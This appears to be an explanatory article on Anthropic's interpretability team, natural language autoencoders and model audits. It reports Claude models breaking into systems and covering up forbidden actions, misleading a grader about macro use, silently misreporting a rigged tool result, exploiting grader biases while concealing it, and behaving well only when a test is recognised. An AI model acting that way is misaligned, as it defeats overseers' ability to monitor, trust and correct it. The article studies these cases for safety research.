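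### Why the team changed course

The simplest way to monitor a model is to read its answers and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This black-box monitoring misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

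The Mythos result concerns what the model can do, not how often it hides anything. But Lindsey argued that such findings make white-box monitoring, the direct inspection of a model's activations, more urgent. *Technical primer* (2026), published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) the day before Lindsey's post, similarly warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops.

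Lindsey also pointed to real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems had attacked people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

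Investigators of such a case need to know whether the model truly believed it was in a simulation or suspected the situation was real and carried on, because the two mistakes need different remedies. Lindsey considered this a natural question for interpretability. The team had put a lot of work into investigating these incidents and a separate one during testing by AISI.

The remaining reason was that developers need to anticipate how training will affect a model's behaviour, including in situations that the training didn't cover. In a benign example from the global workspace paper, counterfactual reflection training improved behaviour that it didn't target directly.

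Lindsey's summary of the new directions lists two practical aims, which are to detect misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing things its developers don't want) when the model doesn't put it into words, and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. The team will also continue basic science, but on "model cognition and generalization". Research on introspection or emotion concepts fits that description easily, unlike the complete inventory of a model's features and circuits that Lindsey described as the team's historical focus.

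### Amodei's goal for 2027

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI, which would probably reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, or a weakness that users could exploit. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again, much as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment.

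The essay appeared a month after the papers on circuit tracing, which had made Amodei optimistic. He was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. The company's goal was therefore closer to when he thought people would need the scan than to when he expected it to be ready.

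Amodei also wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by AI in truly real-world conditions. Models had surprised their developers but had not yet caused major concern, whereas by December 2026 Anthropic had to explain break-ins.

The team's change of priorities doesn't necessarily mean giving up Amodei's goal, which was to find problems. He described cataloguing features as one way to reach it, and a very incomplete one. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, about 3% of the billion concepts he thought even a small model might contain. A tool that finds most problems without explaining the other 97% would still meet the goal. The team published the best candidate for such a tool in May 2026.

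### Turning activations into English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) described a way to translate a model's activations into a few short paragraphs. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like a sparse autoencoder, but represents the activations as text instead of a list of features.

The researchers start with three copies of a model. The first is the one they want to study, and they leave it unchanged. They take the list of activations for one token at one layer and give it to the second copy, the verbalizer, which writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The third copy, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and tries to work out the original list. Training rewards the verbalizer for texts from which the reconstructor can do this well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scored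 the result as follows:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. The NLAs for Claude scored between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average.

The text can score well without being true, or even being English. In early experiments, some verbalizers drifted into gibberish while their scores went up. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model reading a passage would be thinking about. In later training, they also added a penalty that helped keep the verbalizer's text readable.

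### What the audits found

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case where the model answered in Russian, the explanations described the user as a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated response, and they found such examples when they searched for them.

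In another test, the auditors rigged a calculator tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. Deception appeared in them only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers thought it had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive anyone. To check whether the model had worked out the answer first, they used an attribution graph, the main product of the team's work on circuits in 2025.

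The team later found clearer evidence of cheating in Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model used a macro (a shortcut that runs a stored set of instructions) even though the prompt forbade it. It then added a line to its program saying it had used no macros. Its written reasoning didn't explain why, but the NLA's output described a plan to mislead the grader.

NLAs also suggest that Claude often suspects a test without saying so. According to Anthropic, the explanations showed signs of this on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark, and on less than 1% of real conversations from users who had allowed training on their data. The difference is more informative than the percentages themselves, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript if even one of 50 randomly chosen tokens produced such an explanation, a rule they acknowledged was arbitrary.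 In a blackmail test, the explanations showed less suspicion than the model had openly expressed, mostly because the 50 tokens tended to miss the passage where the model expressed it.

The hardest test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit the supposed biases of the automated grader used in its training, and to conceal this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that graders liked chocolate. An AI agent then had to discover the motive behind this and dozens of other habits. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools, including sparse autoencoders. An NLA for a later layer revealed individual habits but not the idea of a biased grader.

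### How far to trust the explanations

NLA explanations sometimes contain false statements. One explanation of a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. They could establish this only for statements about the text, because those can be checked against it. Nobody has an equivalent way to check statements about the model's internal processing.

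*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), an outside test published in July, gives a reason for caution. It used an artificial setting in which the exact meaning of each activation was known. The verbalizer and reconstructor consistently developed private codes there, and the reconstructor relied on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for codes in their own NLAs by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their order and translating them into French, and the scores fell only a little. This makes a code based on exact wording unlikely, but a false statement can survive translation and still help the reconstructor.

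The method is also slow. At 500 tokens per explanation, explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens, and transcripts in real audits are often longer. Anthropic can't yet use NLAs to monitor a whole training run.

On this evidence, Anthropic will not reach Amodei's goal by the start of 2027, and it would need very fast progress to reach it by the end of that year. NLAs are good at suggesting what might be wrong with a model. To detect most problems reliably, researchers would need to uncover hidden motives much more often and have some way to confirm that an explanation describes the model's reasoning correctly.

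### Shared work and scattered results

The NLA paper lists its 20 authors only under "Anthropic". They include Emmanuel Ameisen, Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey from Interpretability, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks from Alignment, and Jeff Wu and Dan Mossing, who had reproduced parts of *Toy Models* at OpenAI in 2022. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the original method while in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and the acknowledgements credit many people on the Alignment team with making that programme possible.

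In 2024 the interpretability team had divided itself by technical subject, into dictionary learning, attention and circuits. Lindsey's group works across such divisions. In *Jack Lindsey*, a profile on the website of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, he wrote that the Model Psych team uses its techniques to audit Anthropic's commercial models, for instance by monitoring them for signs of deception or manipulation. MATS lists his interests as control, red-teaming, scheming and similar subjects, which readers would probably associate with the Alignment team.

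The results are now spread over several places:

| Work | Where Anthropic or the researchers published it |
|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoders | The Thread, with a summary on the company website and a post on the Alignment Forum |
| Cheating by Mythos Preview | The model's system card, then the NLA paper |
| Reasoning without a chain of thought in Mythos 5.2 | The system card |
| Assessment of the cybersecurity incidents | The company website, under Alignment |
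| Neurons as tools for safety work | The Alignment Science Blog |

A system card, the document in which a company reports its tests of a new model, suits audit results because readers want to know about a model when they start using it. Other researchers can do more with a paper. For example, the Mythos Preview case became much more useful to them when the NLA paper explained the method, and the team released code and trained NLAs for open models.

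The scattering also makes the team's output harder to measure. Anthropic's *Alignment* page presents the assessment of the cybersecurity incidents as the Alignment team's work, though Lindsey said interpretability researchers had invested significantly in it. Someone who follows only the Thread would miss both that assessment and the research by Shone and Dunlap, who used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models and to show that many methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge only hide it.

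### Google DeepMind's earlier change

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had announced a similar change on December 1, 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues called the new approach "pragmatic interpretability". They wanted to work directly on problems that matter for the safe development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and to measure progress on tasks they could test now.

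They took some of their inspiration from Anthropic. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the same week, Nanda (2025) described how Anthropic's researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved perfectly in safety tests because it recognised them. The researchers recorded its activations on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user, and used the difference between the two to make the model less aware of being tested. It then misbehaved in some of the tests, so they could measure its behaviour properly. Nanda pointed out that years of work towards near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this method.

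Nanda's own team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of the year it tried to improve their reconstructions, and he thought he hadn't learned much from that. Then the team tried using the autoencoders for practical tasks. They worked well for suggesting unexpected explanations of a model's behaviour, but did worse than simpler methods when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to find or change.

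Nanda, Engels and colleagues recommended starting with the simplest methods, such as reading the model's chain of thought, and designing new ones only if those failed. They encouraged researchers to follow their curiosity, but with a time limit. Nanda's team aimed for two weeks, after which researchers had to find an objective task that would show whether what they had discovered was true and useful.

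Anthropic's auditing game is the kind of task they had in mind, so the two teams now work in similar ways. Their stated reasons differ more. Lindsey emphasised what Anthropic needs to know about models it is already training and selling, whereas Nanda had also lost faith in the original aim. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in 2025, reported that Nanda considered the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead" because he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

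### The case for the older programme

Some researchers dispute that complete understanding is out of reach. Leo Gao argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers were still making plenty of progress towards simpler circuits that faithfully describe what a network does. Cammarata has since gone further, claiming that most neurons are legible. If he is right, researchers can study networks directly and use AI agents to run the experiments, which would greatly reduce the cost of the programme Anthropic is now turning away from.

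Understanding mechanisms also has practical value. An NLA is a large neural network that nobody understands, so its users can't tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggested that a model might be unable to put some of its own information into words. For example, it might be unable to describe a secret trigger for its bad behaviour, although mechanistic techniques can detect the trigger. The researchers used an attribution graph to check what an NLA had indicated about the rigged calculator.

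*The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that work of this kind could crowd out basic science. If researchers count a project as successful when it improves some safety measure, they have little reason to find out why it worked, and less time for questions that have no measure yet. This objection isn't very strong in the short run, because Anthropic's team can draw on tools that it built over several years for other reasons. The danger is greater over five or ten years, because somebody has to develop the successors to attribution graphs, and a team that plans 6 to 18 months ahead will usually have more pressing work.

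Practical aims don't guarantee clear results either. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman argued that calls for pragmatic research won't settle what works until researchers formally define "concrete task". For example, nobody has said how much unspoken suspicion of being tested should be enough to delay a Claude release, so it's hard to tell whether measuring that suspicion better would change any decision.

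Others think the two camps' approaches can be combined. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* accepted the pragmatists' point that research has to be tested against real behaviour and data, but argued that both sides were missing something.

The new priorities seem right for Anthropic at present. Its models have caused real incidents, and only its own staff can look inside an unreleased Claude, while researchers at Goodfire, universities and elsewhere can study the mechanisms of open models. This division of labour works as long as findings from open models also apply to the largest models. If those models work differently, no outsider will be able to do the basic science that Anthropic has made a lower priority.
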